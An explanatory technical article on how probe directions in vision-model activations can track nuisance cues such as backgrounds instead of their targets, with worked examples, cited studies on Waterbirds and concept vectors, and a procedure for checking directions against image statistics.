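# Spurious shortcut directions in learned image representations, and how to detect them

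## What is a shortcut direction, and what makes it spurious?

A vision model is a computer program that takes in an image and returns an answer about it, such as the name of an object or a diagnosis. Researchers study the calculations in between to learn which properties of the image a model detects. Often they find a pattern in the intermediate numbers that rises and falls with a property they care about, like the species of a bird, the distance to an object or the presence of a disease. But the pattern may follow something that only accompanies the property, such as the background, the brightness or the scanner that made the picture. This is an old problem in machine learning, usually called "spurious correlation". *SPELUNKA* (2026) describes vision-language models, which handle images and text together, as still prone to such correlations, and treats finding out which ones a model encodes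 as an open challenge.

### Activations, directions and probes

A vision model processes an image in stages called layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the previous layer's list, and the last layer produces the answer. The list a layer computes for an image is that image's *activation* at that layer. In ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, the last layer computes the answer from an activation of 2,048 numbers.

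An activation can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each of its numbers. A *direction* is an arrow of length one in that space, which a researcher takes to stand for some property. The *projection* is how far an image lies along the arrow. To calculate it, one multiplies each number in the activation by the matching number in the direction and adds up the products. With two numbers instead of 2,048, an activation of (5, 10) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8) give a projection of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11.

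Most directions come from a *probe*, a simple classifier or regression, usually linear, that a researcher fits to the activations of many labelled images to predict a property. Fitting the probe assigns a weight to each number in the activation, and the weights, rescaled to length one, form a direction. The probe is not part of the model. The model's own output on the question is called the *readout*, for instance its score for the class "albatross", or the log-odds of "yes" (the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no"). A probe can classify an image correctly when the readout is wrong, and vice versa.

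The *target* is the property that a direction is supposed to track. A *nuisance cue* is a property other than the target that accompanies it in the data. A *shortcut direction* predicts the target wholly or largely because it tracks a nuisance cue.

### The Waterbirds dataset

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a widely used test case in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new scenes. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water scenes show ocean or natural lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In the test images, each kind of bird appears equally often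 on both backgrounds.

A rule that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever it detects water scores 95% on the training images, and would score about 95% on any new images with the same mixture. It scores 50% on the balanced test images and 0% on *conflict images*, where the cue points to one answer and the target to another.

Real networks fall between this rule and a proper bird classifier. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in the standard way until it classified every training image correctly, including the 56. Its test accuracy was 97.3% when they weighted the test images to match the training mixture, but only 60.0% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. A pure background rule would have scored 0% in its worst combination, so the network was evidently using the bird too, but not enough to do well in every combination.

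The same gap appears when researchers leave the network alone and fit only a probe. Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, took activations from a ResNet-50 that had never trained on Waterbirds and fitted a linear probe for bird type. It reached 83.1% overall and 60.2% in the worst group. When they fitted the same kind of probe to images with balanced backgrounds, accuracy in the worst group rose to about 83%. So the activations held enough information about the birds. The skewed images had led the fit to a direction that leaned on the background. (Some of the dataset's labels are wrong as well, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also gives results on a corrected version, so the exact percentages deserve a little caution.)

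The skew makes a bird direction hard to tell apart from a background direction. Let *t* be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let *c* be +1 for water and −1 for land. Suppose that the activation represents each along its own arrow, as in the toy data of *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023). Apart from noise, the projection onto any direction is then α*t* + β*c*, where α measures how closely the direction lines up with the bird arrow and β with the background arrow. In 95% of training images *t* equals *c*, so the projection is (α + β)*t*, and a pure bird direction (α = 1, β = 0) gives the same values as a pure background direction (α = 0, β = 1). On conflict images, where *c* = −*t*, the projection is (α − β)*t*, and the two directions give opposite signs. Real activations entangle information about the bird and the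 background, and for this reason Darbinyan and colleagues could not remove the background information in any simple way, even with the correct background label for every training image.

### Three claims about one direction

Suppose a researcher fits a probe on Waterbirds and announces a "waterbird direction". The phrase could mean any of the following, and people often slide from one to another:

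1. The direction predicts the target. Waterbirds tend to have higher projections than landbirds.
2. The direction responds to the cue. If the background changes from forest to lake while the bird stays the same, the projection rises.
3. The model's answer depends on the cue through that direction. The change of background shifts the readout, and does so because it shifts the projection.

Accuracy on new images from the same source supports only the claim about prediction. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network could therefore classify the images in at least three ways: by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by location. Testing it on new images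 with the same arrangement can't show which rule it uses. When the researchers moved the shapes around, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had been using location. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on the training data and on similar test data but fails on data that differ systematically.

That definition concerns the behaviour of a whole model. A direction is a component inside a model, so a model can contain a direction that tracks the background without using the background to classify birds. Any competent vision model probably distinguishes lakes from forests somewhere in its activations, and in the Waterbirds training images such a direction would predict bird type 95% of the time. If the readout doesn't use that direction to classify birds, the model has no fault and the researcher has mislabelled the direction.

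Changing the background may shift both the projection onto a direction and the readout, even when the readout changes because of other directions, since a network can encode the background along many directions at once. A change in the readout therefore shows that the answer depends on the cue, but not that it depends on this particular direction.

*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) describes a linear probe on activations from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The probe correctly classified 98% of landbirds on land but only 48% of waterbirds on land. After the researchers deleted the part of the activation that corresponded to land-background concepts such as "bamboo", accuracy on the waterbirds rose to 60% and accuracy on the landbirds barely changed. This is good evidence that the probe had been relying on the background. It doesn't show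 how CLIP itself would label the birds, because the researchers didn't test CLIP's own readout.

### When context is evidence

Habitat is evidence about species. A birdwatcher who glimpses a distant shape over open sea is right to think of gulls before woodpeckers, and it would be odd to call every use of habitat an error. So what makes a cue spurious?

In statistics, two variables are spuriously correlated when their relationship is coincidental or confounded by an external variable (*The Clever Hans Mirage*, 2024). But a cue can be useful for prediction without being a cause. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon drives both the size of the tides and the brightness of the night. A model that predicted the tides from brightness might still do fairly well from year to year,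 because the link between them is stable.

Bell and Wang also looked at how machine-learning researchers use the word "spurious". Of the 287 papers in their sample, only 12 relied on a causal definition. The most common complaint, in 126 papers, was that the correlation would fail to generalise to new data. Another 104 called the cue irrelevant to the task, 80 called it harmful, and 53 objected that a human would not use it (a paper could count in more than one category). Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness depends on what the developer or user intends and expects, and is rarely a property of the data alone. They also point out, fairly, that researchers who appeal to generalisation seldom specify which new data they mean, and that no correlation holds in every conceivable dataset.

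Judging whether a direction is spurious requires stating in advance what the task is and where people will use the model. In the Waterbirds dataset, only the bird is meant to matter, and the test set breaks the link between bird and background, so a background direction counts as a shortcut. The same direction might be useful evidence in a program that sorts ordinary wildlife photographs, because wild gulls do spend their time near water. A useful cue can also become spurious when a model is used somewhere new. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that could identify the hospital from cues such as a metal token visible on its X-ray scans. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, this gave reasonable predictions, but accuracy fell on scans from hospitals outside the training data.

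Even when context is legitimate evidence, naming a direction after the class it predicts can mislead. A direction that tracks water is best called a water direction, even if it predicts gulls well. Anyone who reads it as "the model recognises gulls" will wrongly expect it to respond to a gull in a car park, where there is no water.

### Why some cues win

In Waterbirds, the bird determines the label, while the background matches the label only 95% of the time. A classifier that weighed cues only by reliability would use the bird. To explain why networks don't do this, *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's *predictivity*, which is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, from its *availability*, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input.

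They first varied the two separately in artificial data. Each example contained a core feature, whose sign matched the label 90% of the time, and a shortcut feature that matched it no more often than that. The researchers blended both into a list of 100 numbers and raised the availability of the shortcut by multiplying its contribution. They then measured how far a trained network's decisions followed the shortcut more than the core feature, and subtracted the same measure for the statistically optimal classifier:

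shortcut bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the optimal classifier

The subtraction matters because the two features were correlated, so even an optimal classifier would partly use the weaker one. With enough amplification, networks relied more on the shortcut than on the core feature, even though the shortcut was less predictive. This bias was larger in deeper networks and small in linear models, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

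A feature's size in the image has a similar effect. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, favoured the circle's colour when the circle covered more pixels than the square, again even when that colour predicted the label less well. Backgrounds usually fill more of a photograph than the object does, which may largely explain why they so often become shortcuts.

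On images from Waterbirds, the team held the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and raised the background's. Accuracy on conflict images fell much further than it would have for an optimal classifier, but recovered when the team enlarged the bird, blanked out patches of the background or removed the background's colour. These manipulations are important to the argument because without them, "availability" might just mean whatever a network over-uses.

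How available a cue is also depends on the model. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang (2025) removed pieces of the input to vision transformers one at a time, and found that models with the same architecture but different training methods differed substantially in how much they relied on cues such as watermarks and backgrounds.

A linear probe isn't safe from bias, even though linear models showed so little of it, because its input is an activation that a deep nonlinear network has already computed. *Representation biases* (2025) reports that simpler features, which networks tend to learn earlier, are more prominent in activations than complex ones. A method that looks for the directions of greatest variation will therefore highlight only some of the features a model uses.

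### Clever Hans

Geirhos and colleagues recommend a rule from animal psychology, that researchers should not credit a model with a high-level ability when shortcut learning is an adequate explanation. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst's investigation of Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin, shows how to test such an explanation. Hans belonged to a schoolteacher, Wilhelm von Osten, and tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof. In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst describes how he found out what the horse was responding to.

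Pfungst began with number cards. Hans got 8% of 49 answers right when nobody present could see the card, and 98% of 42 right when the questioner knew the number. Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. The questioner first stood where Hans could hear but not see him, then stepped into view and repeated the problem. Hans was right in 2 of 35 tests when he could not see the questioner and in 89% of 56 when he could. Hans wore the blinders both times, so discomfort does not explain the failures.

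The cue was the questioner's posture. Questioners leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof and unknowingly jerked their heads up at the correct count. Pfungst confirmed this by giving the signal on purpose. When he asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but stayed bent until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six such tests gave similar results. They closely resemble conflict images, because the sum indicated one answer and the posture another.

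Earlier tests with smaller blinders were much less clear because Hans strained to look past the blinders. In 39 of 108 tests, Pfungst could not decide whether the horse had seen the questioner. Hans answered correctly in 72% of those undecided tests, and von Osten counted them as tests without sight, which made it look as if Hans needed no visual signs. An edit that leaves part of the old background in an image can lead to the same mistake.

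## How can a probe trained on the target end up pointing at the cue?

Every method for finding a direction starts with two sets of activations, one from images that have the target property and one from images that don't, and returns a direction that separates them. If the two sets of images also differ in background, the direction can track the background instead of the target and still meet the method's criterion, because it separates the two sets.

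### Extraction recipes

The simplest method for finding a probe direction is to take the difference of class means. The researcher averages the activations of the waterbird images, subtracts the average for the landbird images, and rescales the result to length one.

The other recipes each fit a probe but choose its weights differently. Logistic regression multiplies the activation by a weight vector, adds a constant and converts the result into a probability. Fitting adjusts the weights to make the observed labels as probable as possible. A linear support vector machine (SVM) finds the boundary with the widest gap between the classes, with a penalty for images that fall inside the gap or on the wrong side. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) starts from the difference of means and corrects it for the spread within each class, so an activation value that varies a lot among waterbirds gets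 less weight.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, applied the idea to concepts that a user chooses after the model has finished training. The user collects images that show the concept, such as stripes, and a comparison set that doesn't. A linear classifier separates the two sets of activations, and its weight vector is the *concept activation vector*, or CAV. Their method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), then measures how a class score responds to a small step along that vector:

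sensitivity(x) = ∇f(h(x)) · v

Here h(x) is the activation for image x, f is the part of the model that turns the activation into the class score, and v is the CAV. The gradient ∇f gives how fast the score rises as each number in the activation increases. The TCAV score is the fraction of a chosen set of images for which the sensitivity is positive, so a score near 0.5 means the concept has no consistent effect. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes a variant that averages the sensitivities themselves over the images the model assigns to the class, and uses a t-test to compare this average with the one for random images.

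A TCAV score is based on the effect of small steps along v in the model's activations, which may not match the effect of changing the image. Any error in v also carries over to the score. If a "gull" vector mostly follows the sea, a high score means that the model is sensitive to the sea. The comparison set matters as much as the concept images, since a vector fitted to separate gulls at sea from random street photographs could do so without any information about birds.

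### A worked example

Suppose that an activation contains only two numbers. With *t* for the bird and *c* for the background, each +1 or −1 as before, the activation is

h = *t* · a + *c* · b + noise, with a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 3)

The bird moves the first number up or down by one unit, and the background moves the second up or down by three. The noise in the two numbers is independent and has a standard deviation of one. Bird and background agree in 95% of images, so the correlation between *t* and *c* is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9.

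Among waterbirds, *t* is always 1 and *c* averages 0.9, which puts the average activation at (1, 2.7). The landbird average is (−1, −2.7). The difference of means thus points along (1, 2.7), and its cosine with the cue axis is 2.7 / √(1 + 2.7²) = 0.94. (A cosine of 1 means that two directions coincide, and a cosine of 0 that they are perpendicular.)

For LDA we also need the variance within each class. The first number varies only because of noise, so its variance is 1. The second also varies because some waterbirds appear on land, and its variance is 9 × (1 − 0.9²) + 1 = 2.71. The two numbers are uncorrelated within a class, so LDA divides each component of the mean difference by its variance. This gives the direction (1, 2.7/2.71), or about (1, 1.0), which has a cosine of 0.71 with the cue axis.

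The average waterbird on land is at (1, −3). Before rescaling, its projection is 1 − 8.1 = −7.1 onto the difference of means and 1 − 3.0 = −2.0 onto the LDA direction. Both values are below the boundary at zero, so both methods classify it as a landbird.

A cosine of 0.71 makes the LDA direction look like an even compromise, but the activation represents the background three times as strongly as the bird. Switching the background therefore moves the projection three times as far as switching the bird does. The accuracies show the result:

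| Direction | Cosine with cue axis | Accuracy at 95% agreement | Accuracy on balanced images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure target, (1, 0) | 0 | 84% | 84% |
| Difference of means, (1, 2.7) | 0.94 | 95% | 50% |
| LDA, (1, 1.0) | 0.71 | 95% | 54% |

The pure target direction is the least accurate of the three on the skewed data because the bird signal is weak compared with the noise. Selecting a direction by its accuracy on new images from the same source would therefore rule out the one that tracks only the bird. With a balanced training set, *c* averages zero in both classes, and both recipes return (1, 0).

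When the target and cue agree perfectly, *t* always equals *c*, so the activation is *t*(a + b) plus noise and the data depend only on the sum a + b = (1, 3). The data would be the same if the bird produced (0, 3) and the background (1, 0), or if the bird produced all of (1, 3) and the background nothing. Neither more images of the same kind nor a better classifier can distinguish these cases.

Only conflict images can separate the two properties, because their average gives a − b. At 95% agreement, they make up one image in twenty. If the background is also labelled, a researcher can estimate a and b by regressing the activation on both labels. With a correlation of 0.9, though, the variance of those estimates is about five times what it would be in a balanced set of the same size. In practice, conflict images can be very scarce. The Waterbirds training set, for example, has only 56 images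 of waterbirds on land.

### Decoding weights and encoding patterns

Even without a correlated cue, a classifier's weights can be misleading about how a model represents a property. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes this problem in brain recordings. Neuroscientists often fit a classifier to signals from many channels, such as electrodes, and assume that a channel with a large weight is involved in the mental process they are studying.

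In the simplest example, one channel records the signal of interest plus a heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. The best weights are (1, −1), because subtracting the heartbeat leaves the signal. The heartbeat channel gets a weight of the same size as the other channel's, although it contains none of the signal.

In another of their examples, two classes differ in channel 1 but have the same mean in channel 2, and the channels share noise. Channel 1 alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, and channel 2 alone 0.04. LDA reaches 0.92 with weights proportional to (1, 2), so the channel without class information gets twice the weight of the other, and using the weights to locate the class information would be misleading.

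Haufe and colleagues distinguish the weights that *decode* a property from the *pattern* by which the data encode it. The weights say how to combine the channels to recover the property, while the pattern says how much each channel changes when the property changes. For one direction, the pattern is

pattern = cov(h, s) / var(s)

where s is the projection of h onto the weights. The covariance measures how far each number in h rises and falls with s. In the two-channel example this turns (1, 2) into a multiple of (1, 0), which correctly singles out channel 1.

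*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) uses the decoding direction in a vision model to detect where in an image a concept is present. It uses the encoding direction to perturb the activation and see how the prediction changes.

### Pattern-based concept vectors

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) apply this correction to CAVs. They replace the classifier's weights with the pattern, which they obtain by regressing each number in the activation on the concept label. For a yes-or-no label, they prove that the pattern equals the difference of class means. This gives a good justification for using that difference, the simplest method, to estimate how the model encodes a concept.

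To test this, they used concepts whose true directions they could measure. They added timestamps to 1% of the melanoma images in a skin-lesion dataset and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group of a bone-age dataset. They also generated cartoon birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part such as a particular beak. For each image, they computed the activation with and without the concept and took the difference as the true direction. In VGG16, an older image-recognition network, the pattern was closer to the true direction than the SVM weights were at all 13 convolutional layers and on all three datasets. The SVM weights were better at separating images with the concept from images without it, which is what an SVM is trained to do.

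The choice of direction also affected TCAV. In a two-dimensional simulation, Pahde and colleagues built a model that was insensitive to the concept. The sensitivity computed from the SVM weights varied with the angle of an unrelated noise source, while the sensitivity computed from the pattern was correctly zero throughout. For the cartoon birds, where a network has to use the defining part, the pattern gave the highest possible TCAV effect in VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, while the classifier-based vectors gave smaller effects. All the methods succeeded in ResNet18.

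They then tried to remove shortcuts by retraining models with a penalty on sensitivity along the concept vector. On images that all had timestamps, VGG16's accuracy was 28% without the penalty, 36% with a penalty along the SVM vector and 69% with a penalty along the pattern. Its accuracy on clean images was 82% without the penalty and 80% with the pattern penalty. The pattern's advantage was much smaller elsewhere. A vision transformer reached 73% with the pattern and 72% with the logistic regression vector. For real band-aids in the skin images, VGG16 reached 79% with the pattern and 78% with the SVM vector.

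The theory behind the pattern assumes that everything else in the activation is independent of the concept label. Independent noise averages out of the difference of means, but a cue correlated with the label does not. If the correlation is ρ, the pattern in our worked example is a + ρb, which is (1, 2.7) again. Applying the formula of Haufe and colleagues to the LDA weights gives the same answer. So the correction makes the confusion worse, raising the direction's cosine with the cue axis from 0.71 to 0.94.

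The pattern accurately describes how the activations of the two labelled groups differ, and in these data the groups differ mostly in background. Pahde and colleagues leave disentangling correlated concepts to future work. For now, their method is a good choice against distractors that are unrelated to the target, but it needs balanced data or labels for the cue when the cue and target are correlated.

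### Changing only the probe's training data

According to the worked example, the same activations should yield a target direction or a cue direction depending on the images used to fit the probe. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a very similar prediction in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*. They took image encoders trained by other researchers, froze their weights, and varied only how reliably a cue predicted the label while they fitted the probe.

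One experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers assigned a texture to each class and blended a texture over every photograph. In the fitting data, the texture matched the object's class with a set probability, the match rate, and otherwise came from another class. With ten classes, a match rate of 10% makes the texture uninformative. The table shows averages over raw pixels and six pretrained networks. The "same match rate" column gives results on new images with the same mixture as the fitting data, and the last two columns give results on conflict images.

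| Match rate during fitting | Accuracy, same match rate | Accuracy, conflict images | Probe chose the texture's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57.9% | 56.9% | 4.9% |
| 50% | 84.0% | 50.8% | 18.3% |
| 75% | 91.3% | 44.9% | 29.3% |
| 100% | 100.0% | 11.4% | 85.5% |

The encoders were the same in every row, so the differences must come from how the probe was fit. As the cue became more reliable, the probe did better on matched images and worse on conflict images. The same ordering held with fainter and stronger textures. At the faintest setting, accuracy on conflict images fell from 70.4% to 28.2% as the match rate rose from 10% to 100%.

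The drop was even larger for handwritten digits with textured strokes. Average conflict accuracy across ten representations fell from 58.9% to 0.5%. When the match was perfect, the probes chose the texture's class 97.5% of the time.

To check whether the probes with unreliable textures were simply weaker classifiers that had learned less of everything, Park and colleagues compared conditions with nearly equal accuracy on matched images. In one condition, from a further test, they degraded the images but left the texture perfectly predictive. On activations from ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, the probe from that condition scored 89.1% on matched images and 3.7% on conflict images. A probe fitted at a 50% match rate scored 89.4% and 72.5%.

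Most of the collapse on CIFAR-10 happened between match rates of 75% and 100%. That fits the argument about perfect agreement, since at 75% a quarter of the fitting images are still conflict images. Unfortunately, the study tested no rates in between, and Waterbirds lies in that range. Even at 100%, the probe still responded partly to the object. After the researchers removed the texture, it classified 35.6% of photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

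Park and colleagues also trained whole networks, and found that training first with an uninformative texture did not keep the networks from relying on texture later. Their conflict accuracy was 30.5% after this first stage, and fell to 4.7% after one more pass through training images with a predictive texture.

These textures are artificial and probably easier to extract than many natural cues. The frozen-encoder experiments also don't show whether the encoder's own readout uses the texture.

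### Comparing the target probe with a cue probe

With labels for the cue, a researcher can fit one probe to the target and another to the cue, and measure the angle between their weight vectors. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, calls the absolute value of the cosine "Correlation-Dependent Representational Entanglement", or CDRE:

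CDRE = |cos(w_target, w_cue)|

Singh tested it only on text, using small versions of the language models Llama and Gemma, so it is still unclear how useful it is for images. He trained the models to classify sentences as positive or negative on data where a shortcut also revealed the answer. In one version, negative sentences were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. In another, positive sentences began with "Speaker 1" and negative ones with "Speaker 2". He also used a more natural task, in which the models judged whether one sentence follows from another and the cue was the number of shared words.

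Llama's accuracy on sentences without the capitalisation shortcut was 93.2% when it was trained without the shortcut, and 49.0% when 99% of the training sentences carried it. Gemma's accuracy fell from 91.8% to 60.2%. At that 99% level, CDRE in the deeper layers was about 0.25 to 0.35. With the speaker labels it was about 0.08 to 0.15, even though a probe could identify the speaker almost perfectly. Singh concludes that a cue does harm when its direction lines up with the target's, and that decoding the cue is not enough to predict failure. He also retrained the models with a penalty on the alignment, which improved accuracy for capitals and shared words but not for speaker labels.

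The distinction between decoding a cue and relying on it is sound, but Singh's results support the measure less firmly than he suggests. During training, CDRE for shared words was about 0.06 to 0.15, no higher than for the speaker labels he used as a harmless comparison. In the retraining experiments, the speaker values were much lower, below 0.01. The penalty also raised accuracy by exactly 10.0 points in all four cases where it helped, across two models and two tasks. Identical gains would be a surprising coincidence in separate training runs, so I would treat the size of the benefit as provisional until someone repeats the experiment.

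CDRE also depends heavily on the images or sentences used to fit the probes. In our two-number example, the activations encode bird and background in perpendicular directions, but LDA probes for the two have a cosine of 0.86 if we fit both to the skewed data, and 0 if we fit both to balanced data. Singh fitted his probes to a balanced set in which half the sentences carried the shortcut. Such a mixture must also break the link between cue and label. If capitals appear only on negative sentences, the two probes will tend to align for that reason alone.

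### What shuffled labels can and cannot catch

A common check on probes asks a different question, namely whether the probe is so flexible that it could fit almost anything. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed to answer it with a *control task*, for which the researcher replaces the real labels with random ones. In their work on language, each word received a random label and kept it wherever it appeared. A probe could then succeed only by memorising which label went with which word. They defined

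selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A flexible probe that memorises well is accurate on both tasks, so its selectivity is low. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks at labelling parts of speech, and more selective.

Some researchers question the check even for this purpose. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method reached 74.48% on a control task, although other tests indicated that the probe itself was learning little. The language model probably already represented the identity of each word, so the control score did not measure the probe alone.

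*Response Wide Shut* (Chandhok, Fan et al., 2025) uses shuffled labels to validate linear probes on vision-language models. It treats good performance on the real labels and bad performance on the shuffled ones as evidence that the activations contain the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, goes further and takes high selectivity to indicate that "the representation genuinely encodes the target property".

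That inference fails when a cue accompanies the target. Shuffling the bird labels at random breaks their link with both the birds and the backgrounds. A probe that follows only the background will therefore do well on the real labels and no better than chance on the shuffled ones, just like a probe that follows the bird. In the worked example, the LDA direction has a selectivity of 95 − 50 = 45 percentage points and the pure target direction has 84 − 50 = 34, so the shortcut scores higher on this check.

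The check is even weaker for images. A word can recur in the test data with the random label it had in training, so a probe can score better by memorising that label. When the test photographs are new and their labels are shuffled independently, memorising doesn't help, and almost any probe will score near chance.

A better control breaks the target's link with the label but keeps the cue's. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such a control with language models. Its probes predict whether transplanting an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to the right answer. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the real labels only among states at the same position. The probes still did better on the real labels than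 on the shuffled ones in all 50 cases, which position could not explain. The advantage averaged 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

The equivalent for Waterbirds is to shuffle the bird labels among the water images and, separately, among the land images. Water would still predict "waterbird" 95% of the time. In the worked example, an LDA probe fitted to such labels scores 94.9%, against 95.2% on the real ones, so the apparent selectivity falls from 45 points to 0.3. The activations still encode the bird type, which the direction (1, 0) recovers with 84% accuracy, but this information adds almost nothing to the fitted probe's score.

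## What can simple image statistics reveal about a direction?

Shuffling the bird labels separately among the water images and the land images works only if every background has been labelled, and most datasets have no such labels. But a researcher who suspects a cue can often measure a stand-in for it using an *image statistic*, a number computed directly from the pixels or from an outline of the object. For example, if a direction might be tracking the brightness of a scene, the researcher can compute the average brightness of each image and check whether the projection rises and falls with it. This test is quick and can strengthen or weaken the suspicion, but it shows only correlation because the researcher doesn't change the images.

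### Computing the statistics

Two of the statistics below need a *mask*, which is a map of the pixels that belong to the object.

| Statistic | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Mean luminance | Convert each pixel's red, green and blue values to linear light, combine them as 0.2126R + 0.7152G + 0.0722B, and average over the image |
| Contrast | Take the standard deviation of luminance over all pixels |
| Colour saturation | At each pixel, subtract the smallest of the three colour values from the largest and divide by the largest, then average |
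| Edge density | Measure how steeply luminance changes at each pixel, and take the fraction of pixels above a threshold |
| Spatial-frequency slope | Measure the power at each spatial frequency, and fit a straight line to log power against log frequency |
| Object area | Divide the number of pixels in the mask by the number in the image |
| Vertical position | Average the row numbers of the mask's pixels and divide by the image height |

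In photographs taken at eye level, objects farther away on the ground usually appear higher up, so vertical position can stand in for distance.

Small differences in how these statistics are computed can change the results a lot. Saturation has two common definitions, named HSV and HSL after their colour systems. A pale pink pixel with red, green and blue values of 1, 0.8 and 0.8 has a saturation of 20% under HSV, the version in the table, and 100% under HSL. *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (Kamitani, 2026), which compares brain activity with vision models, used HSV, while *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (Asperti, 2026) used HSL. Edge measures also depend on resolution. In Asperti's data, the average contrast at edges in a set of human paintings was 7.1 at 336 × 336 pixels and 10.7 after shrinking to 168 × 168. It is safest to compute every statistic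 on the image exactly as the model receives it.

Spatial frequency describes how quickly luminance varies across the image. Gradual changes across a scene have low frequencies, and fine detail has high ones. Power falls with frequency in natural photographs, so the slope of the power spectrum is negative. Blur makes it steeper and noise makes it flatter. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) explains that the spectrum gives the variance at each frequency regardless of location, and that a compact object spreads over many frequencies. The slope alone therefore can't distinguish a detailed bird from a detailed forest. A researcher who has a mask can avoid this problem for most of the statistics by computing them separately for the object and the background.

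A linear probe can rely on brightness only if the activations represent brightness roughly linearly. Kamitani's data suggest that some do. He used linear regression to predict image statistics from the output of several models on 1,200 photographs, and measured the fit by R², the share of variance the regression explained in photographs it was not fitted to. For DreamSim, an image model trained to match human judgements of similarity, R² was 0.74 for luminance, 0.68 for saturation and 0.54 for spatial frequency, but only 0.08 for object area.

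### The procedure

1. List the statistics in advance. Compute each one, along with the projection, for images that played no part in fitting the direction, and correlate the projection with each statistic.
2. Repeat the correlations separately within each target class.
3. Compute partial correlations, which estimate how the projection relates to the target when the statistic stays the same, and how it relates to the statistic when the target stays the same.
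4. Measure how well the statistic alone predicts the target.
5. Inspect conflict images, such as bright images from a class that is usually dark.
6. Compare the correlations with those of random directions in the same activations.
7. Correct for the number of statistics tried.

A direction's overall correlation with an image statistic can be misleading because the target and the cue are themselves correlated. In the two-number Waterbirds example, suppose some statistic measures the background perfectly. The pure bird direction still has a correlation of 0.64 with that statistic, although the direction contains no information about the background except through the bird. Among only waterbirds or only landbirds, the correlation is zero. The direction from linear discriminant analysis has a correlation of 0.94 overall and 0.68 within each class, so it must be tracking something about the background.

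When the target is a continuous quantity, such as distance, there are no classes to separate. Partial correlation does a similar job. For a projection *p*, a target *t* and a statistic *b*, the partial correlation of *p* and *t* given *b* is

r(p, t | b) = [r(p, t) − r(p, b) × r(t, b)] / √[(1 − r(p, b)²)(1 − r(t, b)²)]

The partial correlation of *p* and *t* given *b* is the correlation between what is left of *p* and *t* after subtracting the best straight-line prediction of each from *b*. With a two-class target, the partial correlation of projection and statistic given the target pools the correlations within the two classes. Computing the two separately is still useful, because a positive correlation in one class can cancel a negative one in the other when they are pooled.

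Measuring how well a simple statistic, such as brightness, predicts the target helps show whether it could explain the probe's accuracy. If brightness is unrelated to the target in these images, it can't explain why the direction predicts the target, even if the projection follows brightness closely. But if brightness alone predicts the target almost as well as the probe does, the probe's accuracy is poor evidence that the probe has found anything else.

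Comparing a direction with random directions shows whether its correlation with an image statistic is unusual. Brightness may account for so much of the variation in a layer that most directions correlate with it to some extent. In the two-number example, about 61% of all possible directions have a correlation stronger than 0.80 with the background, even on balanced images. A high correlation in such a layer still counts against a direction, but many other directions have one too. Directions from probes for unrelated properties provide a stricter comparison than random ones, because fitting a probe tends to favour properties that the layer represents strongly.

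Testing seven statistics at each of twelve layers makes 84 tests, and about four should pass the usual 5% threshold by luck. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, but this is too strict when the statistics are correlated with each other, as they usually are. A better method is to shuffle the projections among images of the same class, record the largest correlation with any statistic at any layer, and repeat this a thousand times. A real correlation should exceed nearly all of these maxima.

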